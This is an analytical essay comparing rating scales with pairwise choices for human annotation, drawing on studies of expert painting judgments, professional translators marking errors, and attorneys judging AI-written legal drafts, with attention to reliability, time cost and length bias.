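
| | Rating | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 7 hours | 108 hours |
| Mean time per painting or pair | 34 s | 42 s |
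| Median time per painting or pair | 12–46 s | 21–28 s |
| Mean time per single label | 6.7 s | 8.5 s |

The mean of 42 seconds per pair is well above every expert's median. A few very long times must have raised it, most likely because experts took breaks with a pair still on the screen. At the median pace, the same comparisons would have taken between 54 and 71 hours. The mean for ratings is within the range of the medians, so it shows no obvious sign of the same problem.

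Experts took a mean of 67 seconds to rate both paintings in a pair and 42 seconds to compare them, so comparing took 37% less time. This is in line with the Mechanical Turk tasks, where comparing took 27% to 56% less time. Unlike the participants in the small study by Bethi and colleagues, the PPAINT experts took longer to compare a pair than to rate a single painting, as expected if they looked properly at both.

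### Nine experts rating or five comparing

Comparing the paintings gave more consistent rankings than rating them but took 15 times as long. A project could instead use some of that time to collect ratings from more raters. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate how many raters it would need to match the consistency of comparisons, but this can be worked out from their figures.

The average rank correlation between two experts was 0.739 for rankings from choices and 0.621 for rankings from ratings. Taking these as the reliability of one expert, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a panel's average:

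- five experts comparing: 5 × 0.739 / (1 + 4 × 0.739) = 0.93
- five experts rating: 5 × 0.621 / (1 + 4 × 0.621) = 0.89
- nine experts rating: 9 × 0.621 / (1 + 8 × 0.621) = 0.94

It would take nine raters per category to match the five who compared, though eight would come close. Five raters per category took about 7 hours in total for the three categories, so nine would take about 13 hours, while comparing took 108. Comparing therefore takes about eight times as long, or four to six times as long at the median pace for comparisons.

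Zhao and colleagues repeatedly split each panel in two and correlated the two groups' rankings. This provides a partial check of the formula's assumptions that experts are interchangeable and their errors independent. For groups of two and three experts, the formula predicts correlations of 0.87 for pairwise choices and 0.80 for ratings. The observed correlations were 0.836 and 0.757, so the formula slightly overestimates both. The observed values imply that about eight experts giving ratings would match the 0.91 reliability of five making pairwise choices.

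The calculation leaves out the cost of finding four more specialists per category, which could be high. It also uses the 0.739 without adjustment, although the experts already knew the paintings when they compared them. If familiarity raised that figure, fewer than nine raters would be enough.

The range of quality is a more serious limit. PPAINT includes good, medium and poor paintings by design, and any competent panel can separate good from poor. These easy distinctions raise the correlations in both formats, so a panel with high overall reliability may still be unsure about the order of the best paintings. When Zhao and colleagues removed one expert from a panel and ranked the paintings again, 86% of the top ten stayed in the top ten with pairwise choices, but only 71% with ratings. Nine experts giving ratings would match five making comparisons over the whole range, but might not on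 the best ten paintings.

### Would fewer pairs have been enough?

The 108 hours also reflect the use of more pairs than the ranking probably needed. Zhao and colleagues chose 612 pairs after a pilot in which an AI model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged all 1,225. A ranking from half of the model's judgments had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from all of them, and the correlation had levelled off well before that point. This suggests that fewer pairs would have given nearly the same ranking, although an expert's judgments may be more or less consistent than a model's.

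Research on comparative judgment, the use of pairwise choices for assessment, also supports this. *A meta analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019) covered 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), based on 101 datasets, concluded that ten per item are generally enough. These counts are totals across all judges, and the corresponding total in PPAINT is about 122.

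At PPAINT's mean pace, 26 to 37 comparisons per painting would take 23 to 33 hours for all three categories:

| Design | Reliability | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts rating | 0.89 | 7 |
| Nine experts rating | 0.94 | 13 |
| Panel comparing, 26–37 comparisons per painting | 0.90 | 23–33 |
| Five experts comparing, 612 pairs each | 0.93 | 108 |

Ranking the paintings by comparisons still costs more than ranking them by ratings, but about three times as much rather than eight. The reliability in the third row is a different statistic, calculated from how well the comparisons fit a single scale. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* found that it can stand in for inter-rater reliability, but recommended requiring at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. The third row may therefore somewhat overstate the reliability of comparisons.

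All these designs rank 50 items against one another. A project with two responses to each prompt only needs to know which is better, and for that, direct choices did better in PPAINT. Rating both paintings took 1.6 times as long as comparing them, and raters agreed less on the preferences derived from their ratings (alpha 0.309, against 0.373 for direct choices). The Spearman–Brown formula suggests that ratings would need about a third more raters to reach the same reliability, and therefore roughly twice as much rater time for a single pair. As with the taglines, ratings have an advantage only in a larger set, where each score counts towards many pairs.

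### Equal pairs and equal panels, but not equal hours

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the advantage of pairwise choices is "intrinsic to the protocol rather than a sampling artifact", because it remained when they equalised the number of judgments and the number of experts. Neither analysis equalised the amount of work that went into each format.

For each quality, the analysis converts an expert's 50 scores into 612 induced preferences and compares them with 612 direct choices. This is a sound test of whether direct choices are more reproducible than those computed from scores. It doesn't show which format makes better use of an expert's time, because the experts made more than 12 times as many choices as ratings.

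The analysis of panel size also leaves out annotation time. On average, the ranking from one expert's choices correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from the full panel's choices. For ratings, the average correlation was 0.791 with one expert and 0.910 with three. Zhao and colleagues describe the single expert's 0.860 as comparable to the three raters' 0.910 and take it as evidence that comparing yields more stable information per annotator. But one expert spent about seven hours comparing the paintings, while three experts together rated them in under an hour and a half.

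A test with equal hours could have given each format the 7 hours that the ratings took. At the mean pace, that allows about 200 pairs per category, or eight comparisons per painting if no two experts judge the same pair. The median pace allows 12 to 16 comparisons per painting. Based on the 2019 meta-analysis, the comparisons would have a reliability of around 0.70 or a little lower, while five experts' ratings reach 0.89 in the same 7 hours. These are different statistics, and nobody has run the experiment with these paintings, but the expected result for ranking a set of 50 is the opposite of the one emphasized in the paper.

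### Order from choices, scale from ratings

Zhao and colleagues don't recommend dropping either format. Pairwise choices don't show whether the best landscape is excellent or merely the best of a weak group, or how it compares with the best figure painting. Ratings on a scale with defined levels can show both, though less precisely. The paper therefore bases the order of its final scores mainly on the choices and their scale on a few ratings.

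For each category and quality, the team picked three to six paintings as anchors, with up to two each at levels 2, 3 and 4. They chose the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on most closely, and left out levels 1 and 5 because scores at the ends of a scale are harder to calibrate.

Every painting starts with the same Elo rating, and the program then goes through the choices one by one. A win raises a painting's rating by an amount that depends on how surprising the win was:

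new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the expected result depends on the gap between the two ratings. K, which sets the step size, is 32 for most pairs but 6 for pairs that include an anchor, which keeps the anchors from drifting. After each pass through the choices, the program moves every anchor 15% of the way towards a target rating set by its expert score. Targets for adjacent score levels are 400 points apart. After 150 passes, the program fits one S-shaped curve to the anchors from all categories and uses it to convert the Elo ratings to scores between 1 and 5.

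As a check, the team rebuilt the scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.995 and differed by 0.157 points on average. Without anchors, the average difference rose to 0.282 and the rank correlation rose to 0.999. The anchors fix the scale but don't improve the order. The close match doesn't validate the scores, because both methods used the same choices and anchors.

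This way of combining the formats still needs all the comparisons. In *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment*, Mahmoudpour, Farias and colleagues (2026) used comparisons only for items that ratings had failed to separate. They tested light fields, which are images recorded from many viewpoints so that a viewer can look around a scene. Fifty observers rated 144 compressed or reconstructed versions against the originals as the same, slightly worse, worse or much worse. Each observer then compared only pairs in which they had rated both versions "slightly worse" or both "worse", up to a limit of 200 pairs. The whole procedure fitted into two 25-minute sessions.

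The extra choices barely changed the overall ranking, which had a correlation of 0.984 with the ranking from ratings alone. They did help with the tied pairs. Mahmoudpour and colleagues built scores from 49 observers and used them to predict the choices of the one left out. The average log-likelihood, which is closer to zero for better predictions, improved from −1.12 with ratings alone to −1.06 with both formats. Both did worse than giving each item in a pair a 50% chance, which would have scored −0.69, probably because the scores exaggerated the differences between items that the observer had just rated as equal. The improvement is evidence that choices add some information about close pairs, but it does not show that the combined scores can predict how one person will choose between them.

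Under the same rule, each expert in PPAINT would have had to make at least 225 choices for each quality instead of 612, and the expert who gave mostly extreme scores would have had to make about 400. For two responses to a prompt, annotators would rate both and choose between them only when the scores were equal. They would often prefer one, as annotators did for nearly half of the equally rated pairs in HelpSteer2.

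## Translators judging translations of similar quality

The paintings in PPAINT ranged from good to poor, so many of the experts' comparisons were easy. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) paired translations of similar quality and had professional translators judge them in three ways. Translations are also more like chatbot responses than paintings are, because the annotator has to read a text, check it against a source, and decide whether a mistake in meaning matters more than an awkward sentence.

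### Three tasks on the same translations

- Single marking: the translator sees one translation, highlights each error, and labels its type and severity.
- Side-by-side marking: the translator does the same work with two translations of the same text on the screen.
- Choosing: the translator sees both translations and picks one as better or much better, or says they are about the same, without marking errors.

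Both marking tasks follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for annotating translation errors. They use the penalties from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), which assigns 5 points to a major error, 1 to a minor error, 0.1 to a minor punctuation error, and 25 to a segment too garbled to mark. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with clear differences between systems.

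In one of Song and colleagues' examples, two systems translated a Chinese news report about tourism in Singapore. One wrote "new crown epidemic" for the coronavirus epidemic, a major error, and also made a minor grammatical error, for a total of 6 penalty points. The other made three minor errors, for 3 points, so its translation was better. A translator who only had to choose between them could easily pick the same one, but the developer would not learn about the "new crown" error.

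The material was 377 segments translated from Chinese to English and 104 from English to German, all from the 2023 round of WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems. A segment is one or more sentences, and the translators judging them could see the surrounding document. For each language direction, Song and colleagues formed five pairs of systems that an automatic metric could not clearly separate by quality. One pair in each direction was the metric's two top-ranked systems.

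Eight translators judged Chinese-to-English translations and ten judged English-to-German ones. For each segment, the same three translators did all three tasks, so differences in strictness between people can't explain differences between tasks. One Chinese-to-English translator marked far more errors than the others, so Song and colleagues excluded the segments this person had judged, which left 220 for that language pair.

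The translators did the single marking in 2023, for another project, and the two side-by-side tasks on the same translations in 2024. They had probably forgotten most of the details by then, but practice or familiarity may account for some of the gains.

### Low agreement in every task

To compare the tasks, Song and colleagues converted each translator's penalties into induced preferences, with the lower penalty winning, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha for all three tasks:

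| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Single marking | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Side-by-side marking | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choosing | 0.238 | 0.240 |

All six values are low, and even the highest is slightly below the 0.373 that PPAINT's experts reached with direct choices. Compared with single marking, choosing raised alpha by 0.020 for Chinese to English and by 0.006 for English to German, which is practically nothing. The only large improvement came from side-by-side marking in English to German.

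Two sources of disagreement could explain this pattern. Translators who mark errors in one translation at a time miss some, and different translators miss different ones. Translators who choose between translations without marking errors can spot the differences more easily, but each has to decide how to weigh a mistranslation against clumsy style. Song and colleagues suggest that weighing several qualities at once makes choices more variable. Side-by-side marking reduces both problems because translators see the differences and fixed penalties determine how much each error counts.

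### What the extra agreement costs

Side-by-side marking took about 20% more time per translation than single marking, and choosing took about 60% less. Choosing between two translations therefore took about 80% as long as marking one on its own. Choosing saved more time here than in the Mechanical Turk tasks or PPAINT, mainly because the alternative was to list every error rather than give a quick score.

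Whether the extra agreement is worth the time depends on how many translators a project would need. Taking alpha as the reliability of one translator, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the approximate number whose combined verdict on a pair would have a reliability of 0.80:

| Task | Time per pair | Translators, Chinese to English | Total time | Translators, English to German | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
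| Single marking | 2.0 | 14 | 29 | 13 | 26 |
| Side-by-side marking | 2.4 | 12 | 29 | 7 | 17 |
| Choosing | 0.8 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 10 |

For Chinese to English, the higher agreement of side-by-side marking only just makes up for the extra time it takes. For English to German, side-by-side marking cuts the total time by about a third. Choosing takes the least time in both directions. Even for English to German, where side-by-side marking had much higher agreement, choosing would take about 40% less time than side-by-side marking for the same reliability.

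A project that only needs to know which translation is better should therefore collect more choices instead of a smaller number of careful error markings. But it would need about 13 qualified translators per pair, more than Song and colleagues had for either language direction. Developers can also use the markings to see what to fix and to train automatic metrics.

### Errors that two translations share

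Two translations of the same text often contain the same error in the same words. If a translator marks it in only one of them, only that system is penalized. Song and colleagues took the errors that translators had marked in wording common to two translations, and measured how often the same translator had marked both.

| Pairs of systems | Single marking | Side-by-side marking |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, seen together | 27% | 68% |
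| Chinese to English, not seen together | 27% | 47% |
| English to German, seen together | 45% | 79% |
| English to German, not seen together | 46% | 64% |

With single marking, translators marked shared errors inconsistently more than half the time. This is a serious problem when comparing translations of similar quality, because one missed major error can reverse the result.

Side-by-side marking also made translators more consistent across systems they never saw together, by 20 percentage points for Chinese to English and 18 for English to German. Song and colleagues suggest that working with pairs sharpened the translators' standards for what counts as an error, but another year of practice could have had the same effect. The additional gain for systems seen together, 21 and 16 points, is a better estimate of the display's own effect. Both groups of pairs had almost the same consistency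 under single marking, so the pairs seen together were not simply easier.

The display also changed which errors translators found. For Chinese to English, they marked fewer errors in total side by side (about 9,800 compared with 13,300) but more major accuracy errors (3,027 compared with 2,120). They had previously labelled some of these as style or terminology errors, but when Song and colleagues reviewed 50 segments from one system, they found that many of the accuracy errors had not been marked at all in the earlier round. Someone who has just read a correct translation of a phrase is more likely to notice a mistake in the other version. For English to German, the mix of errors hardly changed.

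### Longer segments and stronger systems

Agreement also depended on segment length and system quality. The table gives alpha for the shortest and longest thirds of the segments and for the pair of top-ranked systems.

| Task | Shortest third | Longest third | Top two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese to English** | | | |
| Single marking | 0.218 | 0.202 | 0.156 |
| Side-by-side marking | 0.315 | 0.171 | 0.241 |
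| Choosing | 0.297 | 0.208 | 0.206 |
| **English to German** | | | |
| Single marking | 0.193 | 0.231 | 0.115 |
| Side-by-side marking | 0.361 | 0.285 | 0.264 |
| Choosing | 0.314 | 0.165 | 0.160 |

On short segments, both side-by-side tasks had clearly higher agreement than single marking. On the longest segments, choosing between two translations had no real advantage for Chinese to English, and it had lower agreement than single marking for English to German. Someone choosing between two long passages has to keep many small differences in mind and weigh them at the end. The longest German group averaged only 129 words per segment, which is shorter than many chatbot responses. These values are rough because each group had only about 35 German segments.

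With single marking, translators' agreement on the top two systems was close to chance, especially for English to German. Choosing raised alpha by about 0.05 in both directions, more than it did over all pairs, and side-by-side marking raised it further. Seeing both outputs may therefore help most when both are good, as with close pairs of strong chatbot responses. Translators who only chose between the top two systems still agreed little, with alphas of 0.206 and 0.160.

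### Which system is better overall

Low agreement on single segments matters less for ranking systems, because a system's score averages hundreds of judgments. Translators favoured the same system in all three tasks for every Chinese-to-English pair and for four of the five English-to-German pairs. In the remaining pair, they significantly favoured ONLINE-A over ONLINE-Y in both kinds of marking (p = 0.029 and 0.014), but slightly favoured ONLINE-Y when choosing (p = 0.258). The two systems tied in 37% of cases when translators chose between them, 29% with side-by-side marking and 17% with single marking.

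Song and colleagues conclude that choosing is a cheap way to rank systems but can miss subtle differences because its scale is coarse. Their significance tests only partly support the second point. At the usual threshold of 0.05, choosing separated eight of the ten pairs, while each kind of marking separated six. This may be because a few major errors can dominate a system's total penalty and make it noisy, whereas a single choice can add at most 2 points. Finding more significant differences does not necessarily make choosing more accurate, since a shared preference for smoother wording could also produce them.

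### Why WMT changed its method three times

The organisers of WMT tried both scores and comparisons before they adopted error marking. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reports that in the 2007 round, five-point scores had a kappa of only 0.250 for fluency and 0.226 for adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning a translation keeps. When judges instead ranked up to five translations of a sentence, kappa was 0.373, and they took 20 seconds per sentence rather than 26. WMT used ranking as its official method from 2008 to 2016.

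Agreement on rankings stayed low between 2012 and 2016, with average kappa ranging from 0.260 to 0.405 (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*). Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) had noted that judges often changed their minds when they saw the same pair twice. A system's rank could also depend on which rivals appeared beside it. In 2016, WMT's organisers therefore tested direct assessment, in which people score one translation at a time from 0 to 100. The resulting system scores correlated with those from ranking at 0.92 to 0.997. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, estimated that scoring a system would take about 2.5 hours instead of 8. WMT made direct assessment its official method in 2017.

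As translations improved, these scores became less trustworthy. Freitag and colleagues re-examined a selection of entries from the 2020 evaluation. Among the nine selected Chinese-to-English entries with official scores, a human translation scored lowest. The human translations came first when professional translators marked errors in the same material, and also when professionals gave simple scores from 0 to 6, so the choice of annotators probably explains much of the correction. Error marking still produced higher agreement than simple scores, at 0.58 against 0.30 for English to German and 0.41 against 0.17 for Chinese to English, though it cost three times as much. WMT introduced error marking in 2021.

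Freitag and colleagues' 0.58 is much higher than Song and colleagues' 0.235 for single marking, but the two figures measure different kinds of agreement. Freitag and colleagues grouped penalties into seven bands and checked whether different translators' penalties for the same translation fell in the same band. Song and colleagues checked whether translators agreed on the winner of a close pair. Translators can agree that two translations each have only small faults and still disagree about which is better.

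The 2007 results are easier to compare with those of 2025 because Callison-Burch and colleagues also converted scores into choices. This raised kappa to 0.281 for fluency and 0.307 for adequacy, still 0.07 to 0.09 below direct ranking. In 2025, choosing gained only 0.006 to 0.020 over single marking. Much of the difference is probably due to the baseline, since the judges in 2007 had little guidance on what each score meant, while those in 2025 had to identify specific errors. If so, choosing improves agreement more when it replaces a vague score than when it replaces a careful analysis.

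### Seeing both outputs and labelling them in detail

Most comparisons of ratings and choices change both how many outputs annotators see at once and how much they record about each. Song and colleagues changed these separately. Agreement rose when annotators did the same marking with two outputs side by side instead of one at a time. Compared with side-by-side marking, agreement fell when annotators still saw both outputs but chose between them without recording detailed labels.

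The organisers of WMT had worried that people's judgements of a translation would depend on which other translations they saw with it. Song and colleagues could check this for one system, GPT-4, because translators marked its German translations in two different pairings. After adjustment for each translator's habits, its average scores were −0.29 and −0.31, so the pairing made little difference. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it covers only one system.

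Reviewing a translator's error marks can also catch errors the translator missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had annotators review and edit existing marks, and found that the marks improved, mostly because annotators marked errors that the first pass had missed. Side-by-side marking may work partly for the same reason, since comparing two translations gives the translator another chance to notice problems in each.

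A team that needs both detailed labels and a reliable preference can show annotators two chatbot responses together, ask them to rate or mark errors in each, and then ask which is better. A team that needs only the preference can skip the error marking, which would cut the time per pair by about two-thirds at the rates Song and colleagues measured.

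## Lawyers scoring against rubrics and choosing between drafts

Song and colleagues could measure how much translators agreed but had no independent way to tell which of two similar translations was better. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers from Stanford University and the companies Snorkel AI and Harvey addressed this problem by having an AI model write legal drafts at three intended levels of quality. They then measured how often practising attorneys put the drafts in the intended order under each format.

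Legal work has few other checks of this kind. A client can lose on the facts despite a well-written brief, so the outcome of a case is a poor guide to the quality of the writing.

### Three drafts for every task

The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private test set that Harvey built to resemble large law firms' billable work. One task is to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another is to find contradictions in a set of trial documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the drafts. Its prompt set six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance) to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The team generated 50 drafts for each task at each level, so two attorneys rarely judged the same text.

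The 51 attorneys had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, an attorney received one draft from each level and either scored all three against a rubric or chose the better draft in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. Each attorney alternated formats from task to task and never used both on the same task. This avoids a weakness of PPAINT, where the experts rated every painting before comparing any. The attorneys gave 1,539 scores and made 1,530 choices, with about 17 attorneys per task in each format.

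### How a rubric differs from a five-point rating

Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) describes rubrics tailored to each task. Each rubric lists what a response must contain, with more points for more important items, and faults that lose points, such as invented facts, irrelevant material or the wrong tone. The score is the points earned minus the deductions, divided by the positive points available. On a hypothetical rubric with 10 positive points, a draft that earns 8 and loses 1 for an invented citation would score 70%.

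The 30 rubrics have between 2 and 26 criteria, with an average of 13. One sample criterion requires the response to give the termination fee as $10,000,000. An annotator rating correctness from 1 to 5 would have to weigh a missing fee against everything else in the draft. An attorney with a rubric only has to check whether the figure is there, because the rubric's author has already decided how much it matters. This should reduce differences in how annotators use the scale, as fixed penalties do when translators mark errors. But a draft earns nothing for a good point that the rubric's author didn't foresee.

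### How often attorneys recovered the intended order

| | Choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

Guessing would put 50% of pairs in the intended order and give a correlation of about zero. Tied rubric scores count as half right. Lawyers' choices between drafts did better than their rubric scores on both measures. The gap in the share of pairs ordered as intended (first row) is 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 19), but the correlations make the gap look much larger, as if the choices were almost perfect and the rubric scores failed almost completely.

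The correlations look so different because they describe pooled judgments. For each task, the team averaged the rubric scores at each level, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices, and compared each resulting order of the three levels with the intended one. With three levels and no ties, the rank correlation can be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A task scores 1 if all three levels are in order and 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped.

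Pooling turns a modest tendency into a nearly certain result. If 17 attorneys each pick the intended draft 66.9% of the time, independently of one another, their majority will be right about 93% of the time. With individual accuracy of 54.2%, the majority would be right only about 64% of the time. The results for each pair of levels are close to these predictions, though somewhat lower for rubrics:

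| Levels compared | Tasks in the right order, choices | Tasks in the right order, rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Good and intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Excellent and good | 83% | 53% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 97% | 57% |

The 0.908 is therefore a fair measure of how well a panel of 17 ranks three levels of quality. A developer who buys one choice per pair should expect it to be right closer to 66.9% of the time, and a majority vote of three attorneys would be right about 74% of the time.

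Attorneys choosing between drafts were least accurate when comparing excellent drafts with good ones, the comparison most like a close pair of strong responses. Rubric scores were poor for all three comparisons, and with 30 tasks none of the three rubric figures is clearly different from chance. If random error were the only problem, the scores should have been more accurate for the widest gap in quality, between excellent and intermediate drafts, but they were not. This suggests that the rubrics barely measured the intended difference, in which case adding attorneys would not help much.

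### Time, money and the cost of writing a rubric

Choosing between two drafts took about 40% as long as scoring one against the rubric. At the median times, scoring both drafts in a pair takes about 9.5 minutes, five times as long as choosing between them. Ranking all three drafts takes about 14 minutes with rubric scores and 6 minutes with pairwise choices. The later choices were probably quicker than the first because the attorney had already seen the drafts.

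Even so, six minutes is short. The three drafts for a typical task probably came to around 4,000 words, judging from the length differences the team reports, and reading them all in that time would mean going at about three times the normal speed. Many attorneys must have skimmed. Attorneys chose the intended draft 70.8% of the time in the slower half of the evaluations, compared with 64.9% in the faster half. Extra time made almost no difference to rubric scores (54.4% and 53.7%).

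The attorneys spent about 242 hours on the work, not counting 56 judgments recorded as taking over half an hour. The team values this time at $242,000, assuming a law firm would bill $1,000 an hour. The project would have cost far less to run, because Snorkel AI typically paid the 40 attorneys it recruited $100 to $150 an hour, and the other 11 took part through their firms' pro bono programmes. At $125 an hour, the median rubric score costs about $10 and the median choice between drafts about $4.

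These figures leave out the time needed to write the rubrics, which the team received ready-made. Nagl (2026) reports in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, that each item in the Chinese benchmark PLawBench took about three expert hours to build, including its rubric. Three attorneys would need less than half an hour in total to score two drafts. For a project with only two responses per prompt, writing a new rubric for each prompt could therefore take more time than applying it.

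### Agreement and experience

Attorneys agreed 66.2% of the time with the majority of the other attorneys who compared the same two levels of the same task. Any two attorneys agreed 55.3% of the time, barely above chance. If each attorney independently picked the intended draft 66.9% of the time, two attorneys would agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557), so their choices had little in common beyond a shared tendency to pick the intended draft. However, they were usually comparing different drafts, so these figures could not capture any shared opinion of a particular draft.

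In 206 cases, an attorney scored a draft that another attorney had also scored, and the reliability of the rubric scores was 0.442. The team calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.133 for the number of comparisons each draft won, but warns against comparing the two figures because the alpha does not come from repeated judgments of the same drafts. Comparing them would probably lead someone to choose rubrics, even though rubrics were worse at recovering the intended order. Attorneys can agree that a draft contains the termination fee, but their agreement does not help rank the drafts if all of them contain it.

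Accuracy fell as experience rose:

| Years of practice | Sets of three drafts judged | Pairs in the intended order, choices | Pairs in the intended order, rubric scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 33 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 212 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 361 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 153 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 89 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 162 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

Choosing between drafts worked better than scoring against rubrics in every group. The advantage was smallest for attorneys with at least 20 years of practice, at 5 points compared with 19 for those with four to seven years, although the team describes it as more consistent among highly experienced attorneys. The most senior group chose the intended draft only slightly more often than chance.

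That group had only seven attorneys, so the result may be due to chance. They may also have judged quickly or carelessly. More troublingly, senior lawyers may have a different idea of a good draft from the one in the prompt, for instance because they prefer shorter drafts. In that case, their failure to recover the intended order would not be a mistake.

### Why the rubric scores did not separate the drafts

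The attorneys' scores in *JudgmentBench* were spread widely over the available range, so a general ceiling on rubric scores does not explain the result. Such a ceiling can occur when drafts are too good for the rubrics. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that the scores of leading models rose from 60% in 2024 to 90%, which leaves little room to distinguish one strong draft from another.

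For each task, the team compared every scored draft at one level with every scored draft at another, one criterion at a time. About three-quarters of these comparisons were ties, so individual criteria seldom separated the levels. Excellent drafts earned more points than good ones in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. They earned more than intermediate drafts in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. Some of the cases where the better draft scored lower may come from differences between attorneys, since this analysis compares scores from different people.

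The rubrics could also have measured entirely different qualities from the six in the prompt. To check this, the team used GPT-5.4 to match the 84 items in five rubrics to those qualities, then reviewed the results by hand. They matched 67 items (80%), mostly to completeness. This rules out a complete mismatch but doesn't show that the rubrics covered depth, judgment or nuance well. An item can also address the right quality but be so easy that it doesn't distinguish between drafts. For example, if all three drafts give the correct fee, the item adds the same points to each, even if only one explains what the fee means for the client.

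Deductions could have hidden a real difference, because a longer draft has more room for errors. This happened when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics to the same material. It gave excellent drafts more positive points than intermediate ones (an average of 10.3, against 9.4) but also larger deductions (3.0, against 1.9), so their net score was slightly lower. Without deductions, it scored excellent drafts above intermediate ones in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. For the attorneys, the share rose only from 57% to 63%, so deductions explain little of their results.

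This is evidence against these particular rubrics. Nagl points out that nobody had validated them on graded answers, and the team accepts that a different set might do better. A rubric written after reading several strong drafts could focus on where those drafts differ. The BigLaw Bench rubrics instead set out what an adequate response must contain.

### Did attorneys prefer the longer draft?

The instruction to be more complete and analytical also made drafts longer. The excellent draft was typically about twice as long as the intermediate one, and the higher-level draft was the longer of the two in 99.3% of pairs. Always picking the longer draft would therefore have matched the intended order almost perfectly. The attorneys chose the intended draft far less often, which shows that they were not simply picking the longer one. The size of the length difference also mattered little, as they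 chose the intended draft in 64.0% of the pairs closest in length and 65.7% of those furthest apart.

A follow-up experiment tested the effect of length more directly. Twelve of the original attorneys judged 300 pairs again. The excellent draft stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the lower-level draft so that it was as much longer than the excellent one as it had been shorter before. For example, if the excellent draft had 2,000 words and the other had 1,400, the new version would have about 2,600.

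| Pair | Excellent draft chosen, original lengths | Excellent draft chosen, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate (180 pairs) | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good (120 pairs) | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 pairs | 70.3% | 43.7% |

After the reversal, attorneys chose the supposedly worse draft more often than not. The team estimated the effect of length with a simple model in which quality adds Q to the 50% expected by chance, and length adds L before the reversal and subtracts L after it:

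0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. About two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was therefore associated with length. If the drafts had been equally long, the attorneys would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time. For excellent against good drafts, the figure is 54.6%. The estimate of Q is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.132.

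The model is valid only if reversing the lengths changed nothing else, which is doubtful. Claude may have used the extra words for useful analysis, making some of the rewritten drafts better. The experiment therefore can't separate a bias towards length from a justified preference for a fuller answer. An attorney who skims may also take length as a sign of thoroughness.

The 57% is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, so the advantage of choosing looks much smaller than it did at first. But the comparison isn't quite fair. Longer drafts have more chances to meet a criterion, so length may have helped the rubric scores too. The team did not have attorneys score the rewritten drafts against the rubrics, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point gap would remain with drafts of equal length. The time saving doesn't depend on the size of that gap.

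### Quality set by a prompt

The test also assumes that the "excellent" drafts were better. Before the study, a transactional attorney with over 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of producing the drafts and judged that the differences created by prompting realistically reflected how associates' work varies. GPT-5.4 preferred excellent drafts to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good to intermediate ones in 67 of 100. Its prompt warned against rewarding verbosity, but length and level were so closely linked that these preferences are weak evidence that the drafts differed in anything but length.

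The prompt also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear, or sharp but incomplete. The team generated more drafts with mixed profiles, such as excellent precision but only intermediate nuance, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs in both formats. It put 58% of pairs in the intended order when choosing between drafts and 45% when scoring them against the rubric, a gap similar to the one for the original drafts. No attorneys judged the mixed drafts, so it isn't known whether people would find them harder to compare, as the translators seem to have found long segments.

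Nagl argues that real answers differ in which issues they cover, and that rubrics are designed to capture this. In a study he reviews, GPT-5 graded 205 student scripts from four American law-school exams. With the professor's rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93, and comparing scripts in pairs with the same rubric did no better. Students often miss an issue, so a checklist separates their answers well. Three drafts by the same strong model are more likely to cover the same issues and differ in how well they handle them. The exam study used an AI judge, not human annotators, and measured agreement with one professor, so it is only indirect evidence about how people would perform.

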